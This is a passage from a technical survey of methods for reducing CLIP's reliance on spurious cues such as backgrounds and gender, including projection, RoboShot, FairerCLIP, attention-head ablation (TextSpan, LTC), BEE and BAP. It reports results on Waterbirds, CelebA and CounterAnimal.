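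Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a landbird over water. Suppose the first number in an embedding represents water (negative for land) and the second represents a landbird (negative for a waterbird). The image embedding is (0.7, 0.3), and the class description embeddings are (0.4, −0.6) for "waterbird" and (−0.4, 0.6) for "landbird". The waterbird score is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 and the landbird score is −0.10, so the model wrongly predicts "waterbird".

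The directions don't have to be perfect. Suppose the harmful direction is slightly off, at (0.9, 0.1). Projecting it out changes the image to about (−0.02, 0.22). The landbird score is now 0.14 and the waterbird score −0.14, which corrects the error. Boosting the helpful direction (0.1, 0.9) then gives about (0.00, 0.43), which increases the margin.

They also prove a bound on how much of a harmful component remains on average, assuming that the language model's directions differ from the true ones only by random noise. Suppose there are 100 concepts, ten of them harmful or helpful, and each direction has a strength of 1 on its own concept. If the noise on every other concept has a standard deviation of 0.05, at most 27% of the harmful component remains. At 0.1, the bound rises to 108%, so it no longer guarantees any reduction.

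The noise in this model averages zero, so the bound doesn't cover a systematic overlap between "water background" and "waterbird". Such overlap is likely in CLIP because its waterbird description is closer to water than to land.

RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy by an average of about 16 points across nine image and text datasets. Adila and colleagues also propose a version that learns a matrix from unlabelled training images. Training lowers the images' components along the harmful directions and raises those along the helpful ones. About 100 labelled images are enough for validation.

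### Both methods on three sizes of CLIP

Yeo and colleagues ran the calibrated projection and RoboShot as baselines for their own method, which ablates attention heads. They used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, in three sizes, of which ViT-H/14 is the largest. They also trained an ordinary ERM classifier, the contrastive adapter and a version of JTT that replaces the first training stage with CLIP's zero-shot predictions. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were as follows:

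| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Calibrated projection | 68.1% | 73.3% | 18.1% |
| RoboShot | 57.5% | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| ERM classifier | 35.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| JTT | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

On ViT-L/14, the calibrated projection improves on zero-shot classification by 28.8 points, a little more than in the original experiments. On ViT-H/14, it lowers worst-group accuracy by 32.2 points and average accuracy from 69.5% to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

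Yeo and colleagues don't explain this collapse. For ViT-H/14, the background prompts may overlap heavily with the difference between the two class descriptions. Removing them would leave little to distinguish the classes, and without retraining, a small leftover difference could favor one class for most images. The setup may also differ from the original, because Yeo and colleagues derived the projection with the validation set, whereas Chuang and colleagues used only text.

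The method seems able to work with ViT-H/14. Yeo and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For the ten occupations with the largest gaps on ViT-H/14, the calibrated projection cut the average gap from 67.7 to 32.5 points. The gap may have shrunk because accuracy fell for both genders, but the result suggests that the failure on Waterbirds is related to the prompts or classes there.

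RoboShot is more consistent across model sizes on Waterbirds, but its results depend on what the language model returns. With three different sets of features, worst-group accuracy on ViT-H/14 averaged 59.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Most of the improvement comes from the removal step. When Yeo and colleagues only boosted the helpful directions, worst-group accuracy was 45.6%, 45.2% and 42.8% on the three models. That is barely better than zero-shot classification on ViT-L/14 and no better on the other two.

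On the occupation pictures, RoboShot increased the average gap across all occupations on every model, for instance from 12.9 to 14.0 points on ViT-L/14. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the language model's safeguards kept it from naming gender as a spurious difference. If so, RoboShot may fail on the social attributes where repair matters most.

Neither method helped on CounterAnimal, where a classifier has to choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes. The calibrated projection lowered accuracy on uncommon backgrounds by 1.9 to 6.1 points, and RoboShot lowered it by 0.3 to 1.3. Yeo and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the difficulty of finding one projection that works for many classes and backgrounds. CounterAnimal isn't a clean test of reliance on backgrounds, but a repair still shouldn't lower accuracy on it.

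### Fine-tuning against an attribute described in text

Yang, Nushi and colleagues use the description of the spurious attribute during training instead of projecting it out. They fine-tune CLIP's projection layers on Waterbirds with its usual loss, which matches images with their class descriptions, and add three terms:

- An image term pulls images of the same class together and pushes the classes apart.
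- A language term does the same for sentences that name the class.
- A spurious term groups examples by background instead of class, so that the background becomes separate from the bird. It can use either sentences that describe the background or images with background labels.

The version that uses sentences doesn't need a background label for each training image. The user only has to confirm that an attribute is spurious. Yang, Nushi and colleagues find candidate attributes by running an object detector on the training images and comparing CLIP's accuracy on images with and without each object.

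They compared both versions with group DRO on the same models. For all the fine-tuned models below, group-labelled validation images determined when training stopped.

| Method | Background labels for training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14, higher resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| ERM | No | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| CLIP's usual loss | No | 77.1% | 89.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 73.7% | 90.8% |
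| Added terms, background sentences | No | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| Added terms, background labels | Yes | 77.5% | 90.5% |

Fine-tuning with CLIP's usual loss achieves nearly all of the gain over ERM that Yang, Nushi and colleagues emphasize (23 points on ResNet-50 and 32 on ViT-L/14). With background sentences, the added terms contribute 0.4 points on ResNet-50 and nothing on ViT-L/14. The differences from group DRO on ViT-L/14 are within the sampling error of about 1.2 points.

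The added terms have a clearer effect on heatmaps that show which parts of an image influence the prediction. Yang, Nushi and colleagues scored how well these heatmaps matched a box drawn around the bird. In the worst group on ResNet-50, the score was 0.50 with background sentences and 0.59 with background labels, compared with 0.27 for group DRO and 0.13 for CLIP's usual loss. But the original zero-shot model scored 0.48 and classified only 44.9% of that group correctly, so a good heatmap score is not strong evidence of robustness.

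They repeated the test on ImageNet's "baby pacifier" class. CLIP's ResNet-50 recognized only 30.8% of pacifiers in images without a baby. After fine-tuning with the added terms and background sentences, it recognized 96.2%, the same as with ERM. The test set has only 50 images per class, too few to reveal a small difference.

### FairerCLIP with and without labels

FairerCLIP, the method that Dehdashtian and colleagues propose, learns new image and text embeddings from CLIP's. If Z_I and Z_T are the new embeddings, Y is the class and S is the spurious attribute, it maximizes

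Dep(Z_I, Y) − τ_I Dep(Z_I, S) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ_T Dep(Z_T, S) + τ_z Dep(Z_I, Z_T)

Dep sums squared covariances to measure how strongly two variables depend on each other. The objective therefore rewards embeddings that predict the class, penalizes those that predict the background, and keeps images and texts aligned. The three τ values set the weight of each part.

LEACE also works with covariances, but it can only apply a linear projection. FairerCLIP learns nonlinear functions of the embeddings, so it can separate classes that no linear boundary could. It holds the text function fixed and solves exactly for the image function, then does the reverse, and repeats. On Waterbirds, this procedure took 32 seconds, compared with 1,202 seconds for the contrastive adapter on the same machine.

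FairerCLIP can run without class labels by starting from CLIP's zero-shot predictions of the class and the background. After every round, it predicts the classes again from the improved embeddings. It keeps the original background predictions, because the new embeddings contain less and less information about the background.

In the table, "with labels" means that the method uses true class labels for the training images. The background labels are still CLIP's predictions. Dehdashtian and colleagues use true background labels only on validation images, to choose the settings. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

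| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairerCLIP, with labels | 86.0% | 85.2% | 75.4% | 81.5% |
| Contrastive adapter, with labels | 85.3% | 83.9% | 82.5% | 88.4% |
| FairerCLIP, without labels | 78.1% | 86.1% | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Calibrated projection, no labels or images | 68.8% | 76.1% | 74.0% | 82.2% |

With labels, FairerCLIP matches the contrastive adapter on ViT-L/14 but is about 7 points worse on ResNet-50. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute the gap to ResNet-50's features containing less information about the class. Class labels add 7.9 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 and make little difference in the other three cases.

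Without labels, FairerCLIP is about 10 points better than the calibrated projection on ViT-L/14 and roughly equal to it on ResNet-50. Part of the gain comes from updating the class predictions. On CelebA, keeping the original predictions lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 81.1%.

In *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024) also train without class labels. They train an adapter to make an image's embedding about equally similar to descriptions such as "male" and "female", while keeping it close to the original.

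### Training on sentences instead of images

Text can also replace the training images. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, used GPT-4o to write 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenery and water scenery. They joined bird and scenery descriptions at random into 10,000 texts, with equal numbers for each of the four combinations of bird and scenery. The group labels need no annotation because each text is built from descriptions whose categories are already known.

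They then tuned part of CLIP's prompts to match each text with the right combination of bird and background. To classify an image, CLIP picks the best of the four combinations and ignores the background half. This gives the background its own label, so that water in a picture can count towards "water" instead of "waterbird", whereas projection removes the background from the embeddings.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.8% for ViT-L/14 and 84.0% for ResNet-50, about the same as the contrastive adapter's. On CelebA, it was 85.3% and 86.4%, respectively. The method needs no training images, but it uses group-labelled validation images to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Naming the background in the prompts without training on the texts raised ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 45.3% to 47.2%.

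Yang, Jiang and colleagues also tuned the prompts on real images, about 50 from each Waterbirds group. This is close to running DFR on CLIP with true labels, because the prompts act as the last layer's weights. Worst-group accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with the generated texts, which is further evidence that DFR's 51.9% is due more to its predicted labels than to any weakness of last-layer retraining.

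They also tested removing several attributes at once from ResNet-50 on CelebA. Removing gender alone with the calibrated projection had given a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% across the gender groups. Removing gender and age together lowered this to 69.1%, below the zero-shot model's 75.9%. Across the age groups, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.9% to 69.6%. Removing gender and wavy hair together caused no such drop, with worst-group accuracies of 82.5% and 83.2%. The prompts for age may overlap more with those for hair color, but a user without group-labelled images couldn't tell in advance which combinations would reduce accuracy.

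## Ablating attention heads in CLIP

The calibrated projection and RoboShot edit CLIP's whole text or image embedding. In CLIP models built on a vision transformer, the image embedding is a sum of separate contributions from the attention heads, so one can instead edit small parts of it.

### Why the output is a sum over heads

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches. Each layer contains several attention heads and a small network called an MLP. An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the class token. The MLP also adds a vector to the class token.

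Because the layers only ever add to the class token, its final value is its starting value z₀ plus everything the layers added. CLIP then multiplies it by a matrix P to place it in the space it shares with text. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up the results, so

image embedding = Pz₀ + Σ Pa_{l,h} + Σ Pm_l

Here a_{l,h} is what head h in layer l added, and m_l is what that layer's MLP added. CLIP also normalizes the class token before applying P, by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Both numbers are constants for a given image, so the sum still holds.

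A class score is a dot product with the image embedding, so it also splits into one number per head. For example, suppose an image shows a landbird on water, and CLIP's waterbird score minus its landbird score is the sum of three contributions. A head that responds to birds contributes −0.04, a head that responds to places contributes 0.07, and everything else contributes −0.01. The total is 0.02, which is positive, so CLIP wrongly answers "waterbird".

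Mean ablation replaces a head's contribution with its average over many images. If the place head adds 0.01 on average, the total becomes −0.04 and CLIP classifies the image as "landbird". The edit changes only that head's term in the final sum. Later layers still receive the head's original output, so information about the place can reach the embedding through them.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) found in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* that ablating all the MLP terms in ViT-L/14 lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Ablating all the attention layers except the last four also had little effect, which leaves 64 of the model's 384 heads to examine.

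### TextSpan

Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, so one can describe it in words. Gandelsman and colleagues do this with an algorithm called TextSpan, which starts from 3,498 image descriptions written mostly by ChatGPT. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's contribution for a large set of images.
2. Compute the dot product of every description's embedding with every contribution. Pick the description whose dot products vary most between images.
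3. Project that description's direction out of the contributions and the other descriptions, so that the next pick adds something new.
4. Repeat until there are enough descriptions, for instance 60.

In ViT-L/14, the top descriptions for head 2 in layer 22 include "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", so this head seems to encode locations. Other heads specialize in colors, letters or the number of objects, and some have no clear theme.

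To repair CLIP on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues read the descriptions, picked out the heads for locations and ablated them. This needs no group labels or training, but the user has to know that the background is the problem. On ViT-L/14, accuracy changed as follows:

| Group | Original | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
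| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |

Both minority groups improved a lot, and the majority groups hardly changed. Results on the other models were weaker. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% on ViT-H/14.

Part of the gain may have little to do with locations. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads as a control, the best of five attempts reached 57.7% on ViT-L/14, 10 points above the original model. Some heads hurt CLIP even on tasks without a known spurious cue. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that ablating a single head could raise recall in an image–text retrieval task by up to 1.2%.

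Yeo and colleagues later reran TextSpan on ViT-L/14 and got a smaller improvement, from 44.5% to 61.8%. They may have picked different heads, since the method relies on a person to interpret the descriptions.

### Locate-Then-Correct

Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), proposed by Yeo and colleagues, finds the heads automatically by comparing minority images that CLIP misclassifies with minority images that it classifies correctly. When CLIP mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the heads that favored "waterbird" probably responded to the water. When it classifies such an image correctly, the heads that favored "landbird" probably responded to the bird.

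On Waterbirds, the method has five steps:

1. Take the minority images from a labelled validation set and split them by whether CLIP's zero-shot prediction is correct.
2. For each image, find the head that contributes most to the predicted class's score relative to the other class.
3. For each head, compute the share of wrongly classified images in which it comes top, and the same share for correctly classified images.
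4. Mark a head as spurious if its share is clearly higher among the wrong predictions, and as a class head if it is clearly higher among the correct ones.
5. Ablate the spurious heads and strengthen the class heads.

"Clearly higher" means a difference of more than one divided by the number of heads that ever come top. With eight such heads, the threshold is 0.125, so a head that comes top in 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the correct ones, a difference of 0.5, would count as spurious. On ViT-L/14, LTC marks only one head as spurious.

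LTC's strengthening step is RoboShot's boosting step applied to the class heads instead of the whole image embedding. GPT-4o describes the differences between waterbirds and landbirds, and LTC doubles each class head's component along the resulting text directions.

Strengthening a head can correct a prediction without any ablation. In the earlier example, doubling the bird head's contribution from −0.04 to −0.08 would lower the total from 0.02 to −0.02, and CLIP would answer "landbird".

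### LTC compared with trained methods

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the experiments by Yeo and colleagues. The last three methods train a small network on CLIP's image embeddings.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| LTC | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| JTT | 72.3% | 81.6% | 85.7% |
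| Contrastive adapter | 83.2% | 83.7% | 87.5% |
| JTT with LTC | 86.4% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

LTC improves on zero-shot classification by 30 points on ViT-L/14, but it remains 7 points below JTT and 9 below the contrastive adapter. The gap is larger on ViT-H/14. On ViT-B/16, LTC is about level with JTT.

*Locate then Correct* (LTC) also leads other training-free methods by less than its abstract suggests. In the ICML 2026 version, the abstract reports a gain of more than 50%. LTC does beat the calibrated projection by 53 points on ViT-H/14, where that method collapsed, but its lead over the best competing method on each model is 5.2 points on ViT-B/16, 1.3 on ViT-L/14 and 10.6 on ViT-H/14. The competing methods also use no group labels.

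LTC is more useful as an addition to training. Yeo and colleagues first trained a JTT classifier. Then, without further training, they edited the heads and passed the resulting image embedding to the classifier. This raised worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 by 8 points, to 89.6%, and average accuracy from 90.9% to 92.6%. The result is close to the 90.8% that Yang, Nushi and colleagues got from group DRO with true group labels on a higher-resolution ViT-L/14.

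The gains from the two repairs probably add together because the repairs act on different parts of the model. JTT changes how the classifier uses the embedding, but the embedding still contains information about the background. LTC reduces the background's influence on the embedding and makes the bird easier to recognize. Yeo and colleagues did not combine LTC with the contrastive adapter, the stronger trained method, so it is unclear whether LTC would improve it as much.

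### Ablation or strengthening

LTC makes two edits, and Yeo and colleagues tested each separately on the zero-shot classifier. They also applied both edits to randomly chosen heads. Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Version | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablation only | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Strengthening only | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
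| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from strengthening the class heads. On ViT-L/14, that step alone reaches 72.9%, and ablation adds only 1.7 points. Ablation matters more on ViT-B/16, where it adds 6 points.

This also explains LTC's advantage over TextSpan. With ablation alone, LTC performs about as well as TextSpan on ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, and 10 points worse on ViT-L/14. LTC's automatic search is therefore no better than a person at choosing heads to remove, though it saves the work of reading descriptions.

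It matters where the text directions are strengthened. Boosting the same kind of directions in the whole embedding, as in RoboShot, hardly helped on its own. A direction such as "webbed feet" may overlap with "water", so boosting it across the whole embedding can also amplify the background. A head that mostly responds to birds has less background information to amplify.

The random-head result shows that the choice of heads matters, but it can't show that the ablation step alone is better than chance, because random choices could do damage in both steps. Strengthening a head that encodes the background would make the original problem worse, and ablating a head that encodes the bird would remove useful information. LTC's ablation gained 7 points on ViT-L/14, less than the 10 points that Gandelsman and colleagues got from their best set of random heads, although that set was the best of five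 and had ten heads.

LTC also depends on which features GPT-4o lists. Across three lists, worst-group accuracy averaged 74.4% on ViT-L/14, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. On ViT-H/14, it averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the 71.3% in the main results came from a relatively good list.

### How many labels LTC needs

LTC uses group labels on the validation set to find the minority images. Yeo and colleagues report that this set has 4,795 images, 240 of them from minority groups. Those counts match the Waterbirds training set, while the usual validation set has 1,199 images. If they used the training set for this step, the full version of LTC needs as many group labels as group DRO does for training.

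On ViT-L/14, 20% of the labelled images were enough to find the best heads. That is about 48 minority images, though collecting that many would mean labelling roughly 960 images. ViT-H/14 needed more, and ViT-B/16 needed most of the set. In ViT-B/16, the same head often ranks first in both correct and wrong predictions, so a small sample can't separate the two cases reliably.

CLIP can also predict the groups. Using CLIP's zero-shot predictions of the background instead of true labels, LTC reached 75.5% on ViT-L/14 and 73.7% on ViT-H/14, slightly higher than with true labels. On ViT-B/16, it dropped from 73.3% to 61.8%. The combination of JTT and LTC also used predicted groups to find the heads. In each case, the user still needs class labels to know which predictions are wrong.

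On ViT-L/14, LTC may not even need predicted groups. It found the same heads when Yeo and colleagues compared all wrong predictions with all correct ones, including those on majority images. But on ViT-B/16, this comparison lowered worst-group accuracy to 15%, because LTC misclassified a spurious head as a class head and strengthened it.

*CIGMA*, a 2026 paper, uses object masks instead of group labels. It ranks heads by how the model's predicted probabilities change when the object or its surroundings are masked. Intervening on the background heads raised the accuracy of three large vision-language models by 7.6 to 24.8 points on standard image datasets. These results can't be compared with LTC's because they are not worst-group accuracies.

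### What the ablated heads encode

Yeo and colleagues found that the heads LTC ablates seem to encode the association between background and bird, rather than recognize water and land.

To test this, they asked CLIP to classify the background and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. These heads were not the ones LTC had marked as spurious. Ablating these background heads made CLIP much worse at recognizing backgrounds, while ablating LTC's spurious heads had a much smaller effect. After LTC's ablation, CLIP also remained fairly good at naming the bird and the background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean".

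They then captioned the images with a vision-language model and measured how much each word contributed to the match between a caption and a head's output. For the head that LTC ablates in ViT-L/14, the most important words included "beak", "warbler" and "gull" as well as "bamboo", "lake" and "forest". The words for the main background head were nearly all about scenery, and those for the class head were mostly kinds of bird.

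A person using TextSpan would probably miss the head that LTC ablates, because its top descriptions include dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish and boats, which don't suggest a location. The main background head is head 2 in layer 22, which Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "Locations". LTC leaves it in place, so CLIP can still use it to describe the scene.

The word scores also fit a simpler explanation, that the ablated head responds to both birds and backgrounds without linking them. In that case, ablating it would also remove some information about the bird, which could be one reason ablation alone helps so little on ViT-L/14.

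### CounterAnimal

The gains on Waterbirds barely carry over to CounterAnimal, the wildlife dataset with common and uncommon backgrounds. Yeo and colleagues ablated the heads they had found on Waterbirds. For the strengthening step, they paired each of the 45 animals with the class that CLIP most often confused it with, and used CLIP's first prediction to choose a pair for each image.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
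|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| TextSpan | 52.6% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| LTC | 55.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% |

These are accuracies on uncommon backgrounds. LTC is the only editing method tested that didn't lower them, but its gain is at most 1.1 points. On ViT-L/14, the gain is about 12 of 5,926 images. It may not come from reduced reliance on the background, because strengthening could instead help CLIP distinguish similar species. If much of the drop on CounterAnimal is due to viewpoint and scale, as *Concept Regions Matter* suggests, ablating background heads could not recover that part of it.

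### Gender heads

Head editing has also reduced gender bias, although the size of the effect depends on the measure. When Yeo and colleagues tested LTC on the generated pictures of people at work, it cut the average gap for the ten most biased occupations on ViT-L/14 from 54.7 to 18.0 points, while the calibrated projection cut it to 29.7.

The controls make this result harder to interpret. Ablating the gender heads alone cut the gap to 43.7 points, but ablating and strengthening random heads cut it to 35.3. As with the calibrated projection, part of the reduction may reflect lower accuracy.

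In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested ablation on ViT-L/14 more carefully. They used 25,416 real photographs of people in 42 occupations and looked for heads whose output matched descriptions of gender. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (the predicted occupations don't depend on gender) to 1 (they depend on it completely).

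Ablating four heads lowered this measure of bias from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Ablating four random heads from the same layers left the bias at 0.381 on average. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen heads, because Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one with the least bias on the same images.

Most of the effect came from one head, number 4 in the last layer, which LTC had also identified as a gender head. Ablating it alone raised the share of female doctors that CLIP classified as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%, while the share for male doctors rose only from 37.2% to 38.3%. But after all four ablations, accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because CLIP misclassified more of them as doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend using ablation to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

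The same approach failed for age. Ablating the three heads that best matched descriptions of age lowered the overall bias only from 0.224 to 0.222. CLIP still recognized about 90% of young guards and 45% of older ones. Information about age may be spread over too many heads for a small set of ablations to remove it.

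## Training data with no counterexamples

Most of the repairs described so far use minority images at some stage, but some datasets have none, for instance because of how the images were collected. Researchers study this case with a version of Waterbirds in which all 3,694 landbirds in the training set are on land and all 1,101 waterbirds are on water. The test set still contains all four groups.

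### Why the data can't identify the cue

With only two groups left, the group label is the same as the class label, so reweighting by group only balances the classes. Group DRO minimizes the higher of the two class losses, but a network that uses only the background can bring both losses to zero, and so can one that uses only the bird. No choice of weights makes one solution better than the other. DFR takes as many images from each group as the smallest group contains, which is now zero.

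Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose the task were to tell water scenes from land scenes instead of classifying the birds. The images and labels would be identical, but the background would be the right feature to use and the bird would be the spurious one. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two tasks, so information about which feature to use has to come from outside that data.

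They also measured how much worst-group accuracy falls when the minority images disappear from the training set:

| Method | Standard Waterbirds | No minority images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Reweighting by group | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| JTT | 86.4% | 61.3% |

Even these figures may be too high, because the validation set still had 599 minority images and Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on that set peaked. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, used ordinary validation accuracy instead. Without minority images, they got 33.4% with ERM, 27.6% with group DRO and 15.1% with DFR.

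Many concept-based methods also fail without counterexamples. One can't fit a CAV by comparing landbirds on water with landbirds on land if there are no landbirds on water. NeuronTune needs informative mistakes, and a model that relies on the background makes few mistakes on held-out images with the same pairing of bird and background. Concept DRO would still have two empty groups even if it labeled every background correctly.

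A network trained without counterexamples may still have learned the features it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a model without minority images, and it reached 94% accuracy once they replaced the test backgrounds with grey. Outside knowledge therefore only has to steer the classifier towards features the network already has. That knowledge can come from text, a pretrained model or generated images, which is why CFKD can also run when some groups have no training images.

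### BEE: reading the cue from the classifier's weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for the spurious cue in the weights of a trained classifier instead of in its errors. Their method, BEE, relies on the fact that a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings has weight vectors in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. One can therefore compare the weights directly with words:

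1. Start each class's weight vector at the text embedding of the class name, then train the classifier on the images with ERM.
2. Caption the training images with another model and extract keywords from the captions.
3. Remove the keywords that name a class or one of its members, such as "duck". A language model does most of this filtering, and WordNet, a database of word meanings, catches obvious cases that it missed.
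4. Score each remaining concept for each class. The score is the dot product of the concept's embedding with that class's weights, minus the lowest such dot product for any class.
5. Sort the scores and draw a straight line from the highest to the lowest. Keep the concepts above the point where the curve of scores falls furthest below the line.

If "lake" has a dot product of 0.30 with the waterbird weights and 0.18 with the landbird weights, it scores 0.12 for waterbirds and zero for landbirds. A word like "photo", with dot products of 0.25 and 0.24, would score only 0.01 for waterbirds, so BEE would probably ignore it.

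On Waterbirds, BEE selected "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "water", "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. It also selected "swimming" and "flying", which describe the bird rather than the scene. The filter removes bird names but not every word that might help to recognize a bird.

BEE can also find cues that an ordinary validation set would not reveal. In a CLIP model trained on ImageNet, it linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues then generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firemen and no fire truck. The model classified 93.4% of them as "fire truck" and 5.3% as peafowl, although it had correctly classified every peafowl in pictures without firemen.

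### Penalizing the concepts

To repair the classifier, Păduraru and colleagues train it again with a penalty for each selected concept. If b is the concept's text embedding and there are N classes with weights w_k, the penalty is

(τ²/N) Σ (w_k·b − m)²

where m is the average of w_k·b over the classes and τ is 100, the factor by which CLIP scales its similarities. For "lake", the average is 0.24 and both classes are 0.06 away from it, so the penalty is 10,000 × 0.0036 = 36. They average the penalties over all the concepts, multiply the result by 0.1 and add it to the usual loss.

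The penalty is zero when the concept vector b has the same dot product with every class's weight vector. With two classes, the difference between their weight vectors is then perpendicular to b, as it would be after projecting b out of the weights. BEE therefore works as a soft projection, and the classifier can adjust its other weights at the same time.

The table shows worst-group accuracy after Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups. One control penalizes random concepts that passed the filter. Another uses concepts from Lg, which looks for words associated with one class in the data and does not examine the classifier.

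| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% |
| Penalty on random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Penalty on Lg's concepts | 50.4% | 8.3% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% |

On Waterbirds, BEE gains 14.7 points over ERM and 11.3 over the random concepts, so most of the gain comes from choosing the right words. Still, BEE's 57.9% is not much better than guessing. Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection reached 68.8% with the same CLIP model, ViT-L/14. It doesn't use the training images, so groups missing from them can't affect it. But its user has to know the cue, whereas BEE finds it.

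BEE repairs almost nothing on CelebA. It found no spurious concepts for blond hair. For non-blond hair it found "man" and "hat", but also "dark", which may describe the hair itself. Gender also affects many parts of a face, so the embedding of "man" probably covers only a little of what the classifier uses. The same CLIP model does far better without any training, scoring 72.8% as a zero-shot classifier.

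### BAP: averaging the background away

The next method, from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026), changes the image encoder itself. It builds on the observation that CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to the sum of its embeddings of the object and the background. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes and compared each scene's embedding with this sum. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer image-and-text model, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions, which may partly explain the high values.

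If embeddings add up in this way, averaging over different backgrounds can remove the background. Suppose again that one number represents the bird and another the background. A waterbird is at (1, 1) on water and (1, −1) on land, and the average is (1, 0). With many kinds of background, the average background number approaches a nonzero constant that is the same for every bird, so it can't help tell birds apart.

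Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP) uses these averages as targets:

1. Cut a bird out of its photograph and paste it onto ten random backgrounds.
2. Embed the ten pictures with the original encoder, average the embeddings and scale the result to length one. This is the bird's anchor.
3. Paste the same bird onto five new backgrounds and train the encoder to bring all five embeddings close to the anchor, by minimizing one minus the cosine similarity.
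4. Repeat this for about 5,000 birds, then freeze the encoder and train an ordinary linear classifier on the skewed dataset.

Zaazou and Thomas compared BAP with several other methods on the standard version of Waterbirds (95%) and the version without minority images (100%). The most informative baseline is a data-matched control, which trains the encoder on the same pasted pictures as BAP but with class labels and the usual classification loss. RoboShot projects out directions suggested by a language model and needs no training images. DIAL removes features found by a sparse autoencoder and needs no labels. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on images the first model handled badly. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and PruSC prunes the network. All figures are worst-group accuracies.

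| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.3% | 51.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| RoboShot | 58.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| DIAL | 59.7% | 59.7% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| BAP, zero-shot | 72.1% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| Linear classifier, ERM | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, ERM | 72.6% | 23.8% | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| WiSE-FT | 67.0% | 22.0% | 67.3% | 21.7% |
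| PruSC | 56.4% | 36.9% | 57.1% | 38.8% |
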